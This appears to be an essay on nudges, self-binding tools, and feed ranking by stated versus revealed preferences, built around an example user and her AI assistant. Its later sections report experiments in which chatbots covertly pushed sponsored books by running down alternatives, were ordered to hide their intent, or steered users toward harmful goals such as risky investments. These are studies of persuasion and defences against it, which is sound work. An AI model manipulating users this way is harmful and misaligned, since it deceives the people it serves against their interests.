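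With a delay, her cancellation takes effect later, perhaps the next morning. Suppose it saves her s points of welfare when she would have regretted canceling, and costs her d points when she had a good reason. By the same reasoning as for the meat-free default, if p is the share of cancellations she would regret, the delay is worth having when

p > d / (s + d)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regretted night on the feed does Ruth 6 points of harm in lost sleep, and that missing something she had good reason to see does 2. The delay then helps if she would regret more than a quarter of her cancellations. For a savings lock, the harm might be 10 points for a regretted cancellation and 50 for being unable to reach money she needs to fix a broken car, so the delay helps only if she would regret more than 83 percent of her cancellations. A delay therefore suits the feed better than the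 savings account, which needs an exit for emergencies.

A limit fixed in advance with no override offers the most protection but works worst when something happens that Ruth didn't foresee. She could soften it by allowing herself two exceptions a month. For most everyday goals a short delay seems the best of the three, because it lets her reconsider when she is rested and makes her wait only one night if she still wants out.

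### Whether the earlier self deserves to win

A delay still favors what Ruth wants in the morning over what she wants at ten at night, and it isn't obvious that her morning judgment is better. Rizzo and Whitman made this point about patience, and it is one that Reijula and Hertwig largely accept, noting that misers and people with anorexia have plenty of self-control and are worse off for it. Reijula and Hertwig are drawn to the psychiatrist George Ainslie's view that a person's desires bargain with one another and that none of them is the true self.

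On that view, Ruth's authorization is more like a compromise between her desires than a way for the wiser one to overrule the other. She can still eat beef from Friday to Sunday, the authorization expires in June, and she can change its terms at breakfast. Reijula and Hertwig also agree with Schelling, who thought that people need better rules for themselves more often than they suffer from having too many. That was a personal judgment, and it won't be true of everyone. For example, an assistant shouldn't enforce a calorie limit for someone with an eating disorder, however clearly she asks for it.

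### Who would use these tools

Boosts and self-nudges take effort, so they may mostly reach people who are already well organized. In the grocery experiment by Sadoff and colleagues, customers who had given in to temptation were less likely to lock in their orders than those who hadn't. BIT's dropouts also suggest that effort deters people, but its answer-giving chatbot lost almost as many people as the reflective one, so the waiting and typing probably put them off more than the reflection did.

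Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that many boosts take a few minutes to a few hours. A self-nudge also takes effort only once and can then work on days when motivation is low. An assistant that offers to set one up during an ordinary conversation would reduce the effort further. But some people will ignore every offer, and for a decision as important as a pension, automatic enrollment will probably still reach more people. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff see no conflict in using both.

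People who do learn the skill may use it to make a choice that others regret. Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, discusses a graphic showing that for every 200 women screened for breast cancer, one avoids dying of it and three go through treatment they didn't need. Women who understand this may decline screening, and more of them may die. Bovens suggests that health officials might therefore "boost a bit less to save a few more lives." Someone who values self-authorship has to accept that Ruth, after learning to compare the emissions of different foods, may decide to keep eating beef and fly less instead.

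### Who writes the menu

If Ruth's assistant offers her five self-nudges, somebody has chosen those five and put one first. A social media company could offer a menu of limits that are all easy to ignore. So self-nudging still involves choice architecture, and a preselected option could amount to version B under another name.

The assistant can reduce this influence by asking Ruth what she wants before it shows her any options, and by letting her write options of her own. It also helps that she chooses from the menu once, at a calm moment, rather than every evening when she is tired. Some influence will remain, so it matters whether the company that writes the menu profits when her plan fails.

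Bovens doubts that self-nudges are special. Self-nudges exploit the same weaknesses as other nudges, and a man who lets his spouse plan healthy meals for him acts as autonomously as one who rearranges his own kitchen. This seems right, and it means Ruth can authorize an assistant to choose nudges for her within limits she has set. Bovens extends the argument to nudges by an elected government, but that is a bigger step, because someone who voted for the losing side never gave permission as the husband did.

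Bovens is responding to *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025), which recommends tools such as One Sec, an app that interrupts mindless scrolling. He worries that individual fixes like this crowd out larger reforms, because politicians and business leaders would rather make people responsible for their own habits than change the system. Ruth can reasonably use an app limit tonight, but a company that offers her one shouldn't treat her midnight scrolling as her problem alone.

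## Whether a feed should follow what users say or what they click

Ruth told her assistant that she wants to spend less time on social media, but the company that runs her feed has mostly her scrolling as evidence of what she wants. Large platforms rely on engagement ranking, in which software predicts how likely a user is to click on, reply to or keep watching each post and shows the highest-scoring posts first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes.

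Engagement ranking treats a click as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated preference, which is what the user says she wants. Clicks are easy to collect, because every user produces thousands of them without filling in a survey. Using them also fits Rizzo and Whitman's view that choices are better evidence than words. But clicking takes about as little effort as making a statement, and people often click without thinking.

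### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a company that wants only to make its users happy but can see only what they do. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love chips, or he may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

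In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self can decide whether to stop. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how long she is likely to get stuck there. Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self, as long as she is still getting something out of the session.
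- W is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each post, that she is still getting something out of the session.
- p is the chance that a post makes her impulsive self go on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. Ruth first reads an average of 1/(1 − q) posts that are worth something to her. She then reads another p/(1 − p) posts, on average, because her impulsive self won't stop. These are worth nothing to her and still take up her time. So, on average:

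Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second figure is below zero, she doesn't open the app, and both figures become zero. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts worth reading | Posts after that | Session length | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
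| Harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Hardest to put down | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

If sessions grew from 10 posts to 14, the company couldn't tell from their length whether it had made the feed interesting for longer, which would raise Ruth's welfare to 7, or just harder to put down, which would lower it to 1. If it kept raising p, sessions would grow to 15 posts, at which point Ruth would get nothing out of the app. Any further increase would make her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

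In the model, engagement can sometimes be a good guide to welfare. Posts that are harder to put down may also be more enjoyable, so the two can rise together for a while before they diverge.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Sugden would reject this because he doubts that people have such a true self. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that Ruth can predict how much she will get out of a visit. If she always expects to leave after ten posts but stays longer, she may keep opening a feed that makes her worse off.

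In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so how often Ruth comes back should be better evidence of what she wants than how long she stays. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system that uses return visits this way, though people can also come back out of habit.

### Asking Twitter users about their own tweets

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets, mixed in random order. The final version of the study appeared in 2025.

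Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility toward the author's political opponents, compared with 38 percent. The tweets it chose also made readers feel worse about the opposing political side.

For each tweet, the researchers asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it seems to have increased use without making people much happier with what they saw. But the small overall improvement also shows that clicks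 were of some use as a guide to what users wanted.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of each user's roughly twenty tweets. The resulting feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's.

However, almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would see fewer attacks on Democrats but about as many on Republicans. The other side's tweets made up 16 percent of the political tweets people saw under engagement ranking, compared with 11 percent in the chronological feed. So following stated preferences might give people calmer feeds that mostly agree with them.

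This problem may be fixable. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed satisfied users' stated preferences equally well, contained much less divisive material, and no longer favored views users agreed with. The original result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. Users might have said they wanted polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them.

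### Likes, replies and values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with their general values. The researchers surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 values, including tradition, tolerance and pleasure. They used a browser extension to collect the users' feeds in September and October 2024, and assessed which values the posts expressed.

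Posts from accounts people followed tended to reflect their values, but the posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. According to the researchers' article in Fast Company Middle East, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, people mostly responded to posts by liking them and engaged with plenty they agreed with, but their replies were often to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the algorithm gave them much more weight than likes. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

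What people say they value doesn't always conflict with what they do. Following an account is also behavior, and it agreed with what people said they valued. X could have brought its feed closer to users' values by giving less weight to replies, without asking users what they value.

X may since have made a similar change. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in August 2026 that the algorithm no longer favors replies in general. A month earlier, X had given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and Bier said this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the 2024 data come from an algorithm that X has partly replaced.

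A clash of values also doesn't prove that a user would rather not see a post. Someone who cares about climate change may think it's worth arguing with people who deny it. The study was observational and didn't test whether people would be happier with a feed that matched their values. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers.

A feed may change the preferences it's supposed to follow. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes research on nearly 5,000 X users, in which turning on the algorithmic feed seemed to make people's political opinions more conservative. The effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. If a platform asks people who have used it for several years what they want, their answers may partly reflect what it has shown them.

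### How to build a feed from what people say

The simplest method is to ask users about individual posts. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, point out that nobody can ask about every post, that answering is tiring, and that a user's opinion of one post may be of little use in predicting their opinion of others.

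In their own study, they interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with unreliable sources. When these people put together a feed for an imaginary person, they favored accuracy and variety, and considered the result more satisfying than a feed that maximized engagement. But it's easier to choose worthy news for somebody else than to read it oneself. The researchers also excluded people whose behavior matched their words, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

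Another method is to ask users about values and have a language model find posts that express them. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used GPT-4o to score each post from 0 to 6 on the same 19 values. Its scores were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual rater's were. Users set a slider for each value from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The software multiplies each of a post's scores by the matching slider setting and ranks posts by the sum.

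Suppose Ruth sets nature to 1, wealth to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about a restored wetland scores 4 for nature and 0 for wealth, so its total is 4. A post about a solar billionaire scores 4 for nature and 6 for wealth:

1 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1

The wetland therefore comes first.

In 2025 the researchers tested whether people could recognize the feeds this produces. Participants saw two unlabeled versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one that the software had ranked by values, and had to say which was which. In the first experiment, with 141 people, the software ranked each feed by a single value that the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. People chose correctly 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider were right 72.6 percent of the time, and those who moved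 several were right 61.5 percent. Some people who could use all 19 sliders found the choice overwhelming.

These experiments show that people can influence a feed in a way they notice, but they don't show whether people would prefer the result after a week. The software could only reorder posts that X's algorithm had already selected. The slider settings matched people's questionnaire answers only moderately (an average correlation of 0.39), perhaps because what people value in life isn't always what they want to read about. So "what users say" can mean different things depending on how they are asked.

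People can also describe what they want in plain language, but they have to remember to do it. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass* that users rarely find settings pages and soon forget about them. Buttons such as "not interested" are easier to reach, but users can't easily tell whether they do anything. Compass, their browser extension for YouTube Shorts, therefore asks people about their preferences while they scroll.

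A user might write that she wants more science facts and no video games. A language model turns this into a list of topics, which the software compares with the videos about to appear. When it isn't sure whether a video fits, it asks her. It may also suggest a new preference after she dislikes something. It removes unwanted videos, and if too few of the wanted kind appear, it plays and likes some in a background tab. This converts her stated preferences into clicks, which YouTube's algorithm responds to by recommending more videos of that kind.

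In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version without prompts, which they had to open and update themselves. Of the videos that Compass users saw, 49.3 percent matched what they had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3 percent in the other group. Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other group made one revision in total. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many unwanted videos they saw. The trial was small, and the researchers found participants through personal contacts, so these figures are only suggestive.

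The prompts that made Compass work are themselves nudges. If Compass suggests a preference and the user accepts it with one click, it may be shaping her wishes as well as recording them. Participants mostly asked for particular topics and said little about how long or how compulsively they scrolled. This is a problem for Ruth, whose goal is to spend less time on the feed. In the two-selves example, the feed that stayed interesting for longer increased both the user's welfare and her time on it. So a feed full of things Ruth asked for could make her evenings more enjoyable and still defeat her stated goal, unless she also sets a time limit.

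### Ranking for goals that users didn't choose

A feed can also serve a goal that comes from neither the user's words nor her clicks. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The study included 9,386 users, whom the researchers randomly assigned to the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives:

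- Move constructive posts up.
- Move constructive posts up, and insults and outrage down.
- Show posts that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- Replace political posts with ones that both sides would probably find valuable.
- Add news from reliable sources with a range of political views.

Participants had agreed to join the study but didn't choose their ranking. On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, equal to about two and a half years of its long-term rise in the United States. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

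Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. All three changes were about 20 seconds or less, so a platform might not lose much use by making its feed less divisive. But users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. This decline was largest for the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Moving constructive posts up and outrage down reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant decline in people's experience, so it looks like the most promising of the five.

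The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. It also couldn't change what other people posted. Both limits probably made the effects smaller than they would be if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

The average result counts against these rankings by Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" criterion. Defenders of the rankings could reasonably reply that polarization harms everyone, including people who never open the app. But that argument is about protecting the public, like the case for Sunstein's carbon-counting choice engine, and doesn't show that the platform is helping its users reach their own goals.

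### What the feed studies support

Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria argument applies well to feeds, since some post has to come first. Libertarian paternalists can also cite the Twitter audit as evidence that, at least for politics, people say they want a different order from the one that gets the most engagement. But nobody in these studies used a feed based on stated preferences for months and reported being better off, so the case for making one the default is still mostly theoretical.

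People who would rather trust users' choices can point out that the accounts X users followed did reflect their values. They might add that people in the Compass trial who had to update their own preferences rarely did, though they may have forgotten to rather than been satisfied. But they can't defend engagement ranking by saying it leaves people alone, because a company decides which clicks count and how much. A chronological feed of accounts the user chose comes closer to doing that. Engagement ranking also fits Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness, if a platform promotes a post because it gets replies and doesn't care why.

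Compass is encouraging for people who want to design how a feed steers them, but its results depended on prompts that kept reminding users of their goals.

The most sensible approach seems to be giving more weight to more deliberate signals. Choosing to follow an account is probably better evidence of what a user wants than an angry reply is, and a preference she has confirmed several times is better evidence than one she typed once in January.

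### What platforms offer

Some platforms already let users choose how to rank their feeds. Twitter let people switch to a chronological feed when Milli and colleagues did their audit. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets users subscribe to feeds that other people have designed, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention tools for building such feeds. Barua and colleagues note that only a small fraction of people on such platforms ever customize their feeds. Epstein's team has made a Chrome extension that reorders feeds by users' stated values, according to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*.

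In June 2026 Instagram extended Your Algorithm, which lets users choose the topics that interest them, to its main feed (Hutchinson, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, 2026). Later that month Instagram began testing ways for people to choose types of content in real time (MediaPost, *Instagram Tests 'Real Time' Algorithm Customization*, 2026). These tests still don't address some of users' biggest requests, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026).

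When the feature reached the main feed, people couldn't ask for more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026). The omission is strange because, on X, posts from followed accounts reflected users' values better than the posts the algorithm promoted. Unless the law requires otherwise, a platform can invite its users to say what they want and still decide which requests it will accept.

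## Whether disclosed nudges still work and whether disclosure is enough

Some people would accept version B if the grocery app told Ruth that it had made meat-free products her default. A platform could likewise tell her how it ranks her feed. But a nudge might stop working once people know about it. Bovens (2008) wrote in *The Ethics of Nudge* that nudging techniques "work best in the dark".

If that is true, the app has to choose between informing Ruth and helping her. Hausman and Welch thought governments should tell people about attempts to exploit their weaknesses, "even if doing so undercuts their effectiveness" (quoted in Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt, *Nudging*, 2023).

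Bovens argued from examples and didn't test his conjecture. In one example, people buying a new car often add an expensive radio, though they would never pay that much for the same radio a day later. When someone points this out, they try to be consistent. Some decline the radio, while others decide it would be worth buying the next day too. So knowing about a bias can change a decision in either direction. Bovens also thought that people who nudge themselves do best when they can forget they did it, which would be a problem for version A.

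Bovens distinguished announcing a kind of influence from making each use of it visible. A government could announce that it uses subliminal images, but viewers still couldn't tell when they were seeing one, whereas diners can see how a cafeteria counter is arranged if they look. Bovens expected a sign explaining the arrangement to weaken the nudge, so he asked only that a watchful person be able to spot it. This standard works less well for AI. However watchful Ruth is, she can't see that her chatbot picked eleven o'clock because that is when she gives in, or that other shoppers get a different list.

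### What an app could disclose

A notice can tell people that a nudge is present, what it aims at, how it works or who set it. Ruth's app could use any of these sentences:

- Presence: "We chose some of these items for you."
- Aim: "We want to help you eat less meat."
- Mechanism: "People tend to keep whatever is already in their basket."
- Source: "Your employer pays for this feature."

Michaelsen (2024) reports in *Transparency and nudging* that disclosure messages in experiments have covered as many as nine aspects of a nudge, so two studies of "transparency" may have tested quite different things. Michaelsen suggests that, to guard against manipulation, people need to know at least that a nudge is present and what it aims at. That might be enough for version B, but the chatbot in version C would also have to explain its timing, and the one in version D would have to say who chose its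 goal.

### Disclosed defaults in experiments

Most experiments compare a default with a notice to the same default without one. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. People were slightly more likely to do what a nudge encouraged if the researchers had disclosed it, by 0.12 standard deviations (g = 0.12). If half of people kept an undisclosed default, this effect would mean that about 55 percent kept a disclosed one. Disclosure had no clear effect on people's intentions or on how they saw the nudge.

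A large loss of effectiveness would probably have shown up in these data, so they count against the strongest form of Bovens's conjecture. But the data are only weak evidence that disclosure makes nudges work better. Small studies tended to report larger benefits, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. Bruns and colleagues corrected for this in several ways, with differing results. Two methods that estimate what a very precise study would find put the effect at −0.09 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero. Another, which models how a study's result affects its chance of publication, put it at 0.40.

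The benefit also disappears in the studies that included a group without any nudge. An experiment by Schütze and colleagues shows why such a group matters. It had 623 people divide €10 between themselves and an environmental charity, with one response in ten paid out. When the page preselected the full €10, people gave €4.27 on average. When it added that the preselected amount was meant to maximize donations, they gave €4.89, or €4.92 if that sentence was in bold. None of these averages differed significantly from the €4.13 that people gave when the page preselected nothing. Disclosure didn't lower the average donation, but this doesn't show that the default still works when disclosed, because it had no clear effect on the average even when undisclosed.

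Defaults account for 88 percent of the effects in the meta-analysis. Only two of the studies took place in the field, both concerned food, and their combined result was close to zero (0.02).

Many of the other experiments asked participants for a favor. Michaelsen points out that the most common one was to answer extra survey questions for no pay. One notice told participants that going along would ensure the researchers met the aims of their study. People on paid survey sites depend on researchers' approval, so they may read such a notice as an instruction. A notice can therefore be a nudge itself. Michaelsen cites an experiment by Yavor Paunov and colleagues in which the message alone had a somewhat larger effect than the default. *Transparent by choice* found, in two studies with 364 people, that participants kept a default more often when the disclosure seemed voluntary than when it seemed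 legally required.

### Whether people understood the notice

People often don't understand the notices that disclose a nudge. Several studies tested comprehension with simple multiple-choice questions, and Michaelsen reports that about half of the participants or fewer answered correctly. In two other experiments, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without a notice, and almost 60 percent noticed it with one. In one sample of students, 71 percent spotted a default that nobody had pointed out. The informed and uninformed groups in these experiments may therefore have differed little in what they knew, so their similar behavior shows little about how awareness affects people's choices.

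Disclosure did weaken some nudges. In a charity experiment by Gråd and colleagues, the share of participants who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62 to 50 percent when a notice disclosed the default. Steffel and colleagues found that a notice made people less likely to accept luxury features for a hypothetical apartment, but no less likely to accept environmentally friendly ones. This fits Michaelsen's guess that disclosure matters most when a nudge doesn't suit the person's values and interests. One hypothetical choice is weak evidence, but it suggests how disclosure ought to work. Ruth would keep the meat-free default because she wants it, and a neighbor who loves beef would switch it off.

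### When a less effective nudge is better

These experiments mostly compare how many people went along with the nudge, which can leave unclear who those people were. In the earlier grocery app example, 60 of the 100 users want to eat less meat. Suppose again that those users each gain 10 points from the default and the others each lose 30. Suppose also that users lose no points by opting out. All the numbers are invented.

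| Notice | Want less meat and keep the default | Don't want less meat but keep it | Total | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 30 | 80 | −400 |
| Users ignore it | 50 | 30 | 80 | −400 |
| It persuades some who share the goal and lets some others leave | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| It lets most of those who don't share the goal leave | 55 | 5 | 60 | +400 |

The notice in the last row makes the default much less effective, but it is the only one that makes the default do more good than harm. By this standard, the fall from 62 to 50 percent in the donation experiment could be a success if the people who stopped giving had never wanted to give, though we can't tell from the percentages alone whether that was the case.

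Because disclosed nudges keep working, libertarian paternalists can say they don't need secrecy to get results. But if people who don't want a default keep it just as often after seeing a notice, the notice hasn't protected them.

### Labels in a conversation with a chatbot

That danger is greater with chatbots, which can argue for an option as well as put it first. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of almost 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models as of January 2026.

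| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page that lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with orders to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

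Accuracy here means the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2 percent without labels to 55.5 percent with them, which wasn't a statistically significant drop. Labels may still have some effect, because the margins of error allow for a reduction of up to about 12 points, but even that would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is also less certain because the researchers tested the labeled version about two weeks after the unlabeled one, with different participants.

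The labels showed which books the chatbot was promoting, but not how it promoted them. The tactics most closely linked to success made the alternatives look worse, either by adding caveats or by describing them flatly. A shopper who discounts the praise for a labeled book may not notice that the chatbot has said nothing good about the others. Some chatbots in the labeled version presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

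Participants could trade their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in every group with a persuading chatbot, including the labeled one. Most people stood by their choice, which gives some support to a defense of the chatbot, but the stakes were low and only about a third of participants preferred the book to a dollar even before the reveal.

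### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

Telling people only that a message comes from AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages about public policies moved readers' views by 9.74 points on average. Labeling the messages as written by an AI or by a human made no significant difference, though 94.6 percent of the people who saw these labels believed them.

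*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions had a much larger effect than labeling it as AI. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label probably made little difference because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, but they weren't significantly angrier.

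Bovens therefore seems to have been partly right about this kind of persuasion. The notice gave several pieces of information, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its goal would put most people on guard, and an honest assistant would have no such order to disclose. The notice may have worked better than the bookstore's labels because it revealed the chatbot's method. Shoppers may also have known little about the books and had to rely on the chatbot's descriptions.

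Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that exposes manipulative tactics during the conversation. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them toward a harmful goal. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. About half of the participants had the interface. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative, and it tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a tagged reply to see the words in question, the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

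People's beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale with the interface, compared with 15.3 points without it, a 78 percent reduction. People with the interface still didn't resist the chatbot in about 40 percent of their messages, and they challenged its claims about six times as often as its motives.

The interface could read the chatbot's own plan for each reply, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce outside a laboratory. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to detect the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly matched those of human judges, who agreed only moderately with one another. For now, such an interface would need the cooperation of the company that runs the chatbot, and a company that wanted to manipulate its users would have little reason to cooperate.

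Every chatbot in the experiment also had a harmful goal, so the results can't show whether people would still take good advice from an honest one. If Ruth's assistant mentioned the climate and a tag labeled this as emotional pressure, she might dismiss a reminder she had asked for.

Users can sometimes protect themselves without any disclosure. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short instructions that people can give to chatbots that operators have told to favor sponsored products. The best instruction cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. Using it doesn't require the operator's cooperation, but it helps only people who suspect a problem and know what to type.

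### What the theories of manipulation imply

On the hidden-influence view, a clear notice can end the manipulation even if people behave as before, because it lets them know what is influencing them. The grocery app would not count as manipulative if its notice were easy to find and understand. The labeled bookstore is a harder case because part of the influence stayed hidden. Shoppers could see which books the chatbot was promoting but not that it was disparaging the others.

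If the objection to nudges is that they bypass reason, it matters why a disclosed nudge still works. As The Philosophers' Magazine states it, the objection is that nudges act on fast, automatic thinking, while only slow, reflective thinking can respond to reasons. Ruth may read the notice, think about it and keep the default, in which case she has used her reason. She may also tap the notice away and end up with the same basket through inertia.

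The donation experiment suggests that some people may think about a notice. Among participants who took longer than most to decide, about 30 percent kept the €10 default when they saw the notice, compared with 13 percent when they didn't. The notice made no difference among quick deciders. But people weren't randomly assigned to decide slowly, so this is only a hint. Bovens is stricter about what counts as autonomy. He thinks that even someone who freely rearranges her own fridge doesn't pick the carrots at the front autonomously, because their position gives her no reason to eat them.

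For Klenk, a notice doesn't settle whether the company cared about giving people reasons when it chose the nudge. If the company added the notice only because tests showed that it made more people comply, the notice would be careless influence too.

On Noggle's Mistake Account, a notice helps only if it prevents a mistake. A shopper who knows that one book is sponsored may still be making a mistake if she has come to believe that the others are dull. The chatbot in version C could tell Ruth, "I'm writing now because you tend to agree with me when you're tired." That would fully disclose its method, but Ruth would still be tired and could still agree by mistake.

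## How far AI can change what people do

People who hope AI will help Ruth keep her resolutions and people who fear it will steer her for somebody else's benefit both assume that it can change what she does. Researchers have tested whether AI can steer people's choices about diets, exercise, petitions, donations and investments. The largest effects come from experiments in which someone talks to a chatbot for a few minutes and then makes a single decision. The effects are much smaller on what people do day after day, which is most of what Ruth wants to change.

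### Ordinary nudges as a yardstick

A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues concluded that nudges work in many areas of life. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* reports that it pooled more than 440 results from over 200 studies, and *Emotion Beyond Bias* puts the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. If half of people would do something without a nudge, an effect of this size would raise the share to about two-thirds.

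Mertens and colleagues also found moderate publication bias (disappointing results going unpublished). In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) called this bias "the real headline". After correcting for it with their own method, they found no evidence that nudges are effective. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also read the data much less favorably than Mertens and colleagues did.

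A few nudges can have large effects even when most are weak and the average effect is close to zero. Automatic enrollment, for example, has a large effect on who joins a retirement plan. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* describes an earlier meta-analysis on healthy eating, in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than labeling it or using attractive pictures. This suggests that rearranging Ruth's grocery app might change what she buys more than telling her about lentils would.

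The economist Stefano DellaVigna and the public policy scholar Elizabeth Linos compared nudges in academic journals with nudges tested by "nudge units", organizations such as BIT that design them for governments and other clients. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* reports that the average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the academic studies but only 1.4 in the nudge units' tests, and that publication bias may explain much of the gap. If half of people would act without a nudge, an effect of 8.7 points would raise the share to about 59 percent, and an effect of 1.4 points would raise it to about 51 percent.

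One result is encouraging for an assistant that serves a person's own goals. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it promotes. Ruth should therefore be easier to nudge toward lentils than her neighbor who loves beef.

### Coaching people toward their own goals

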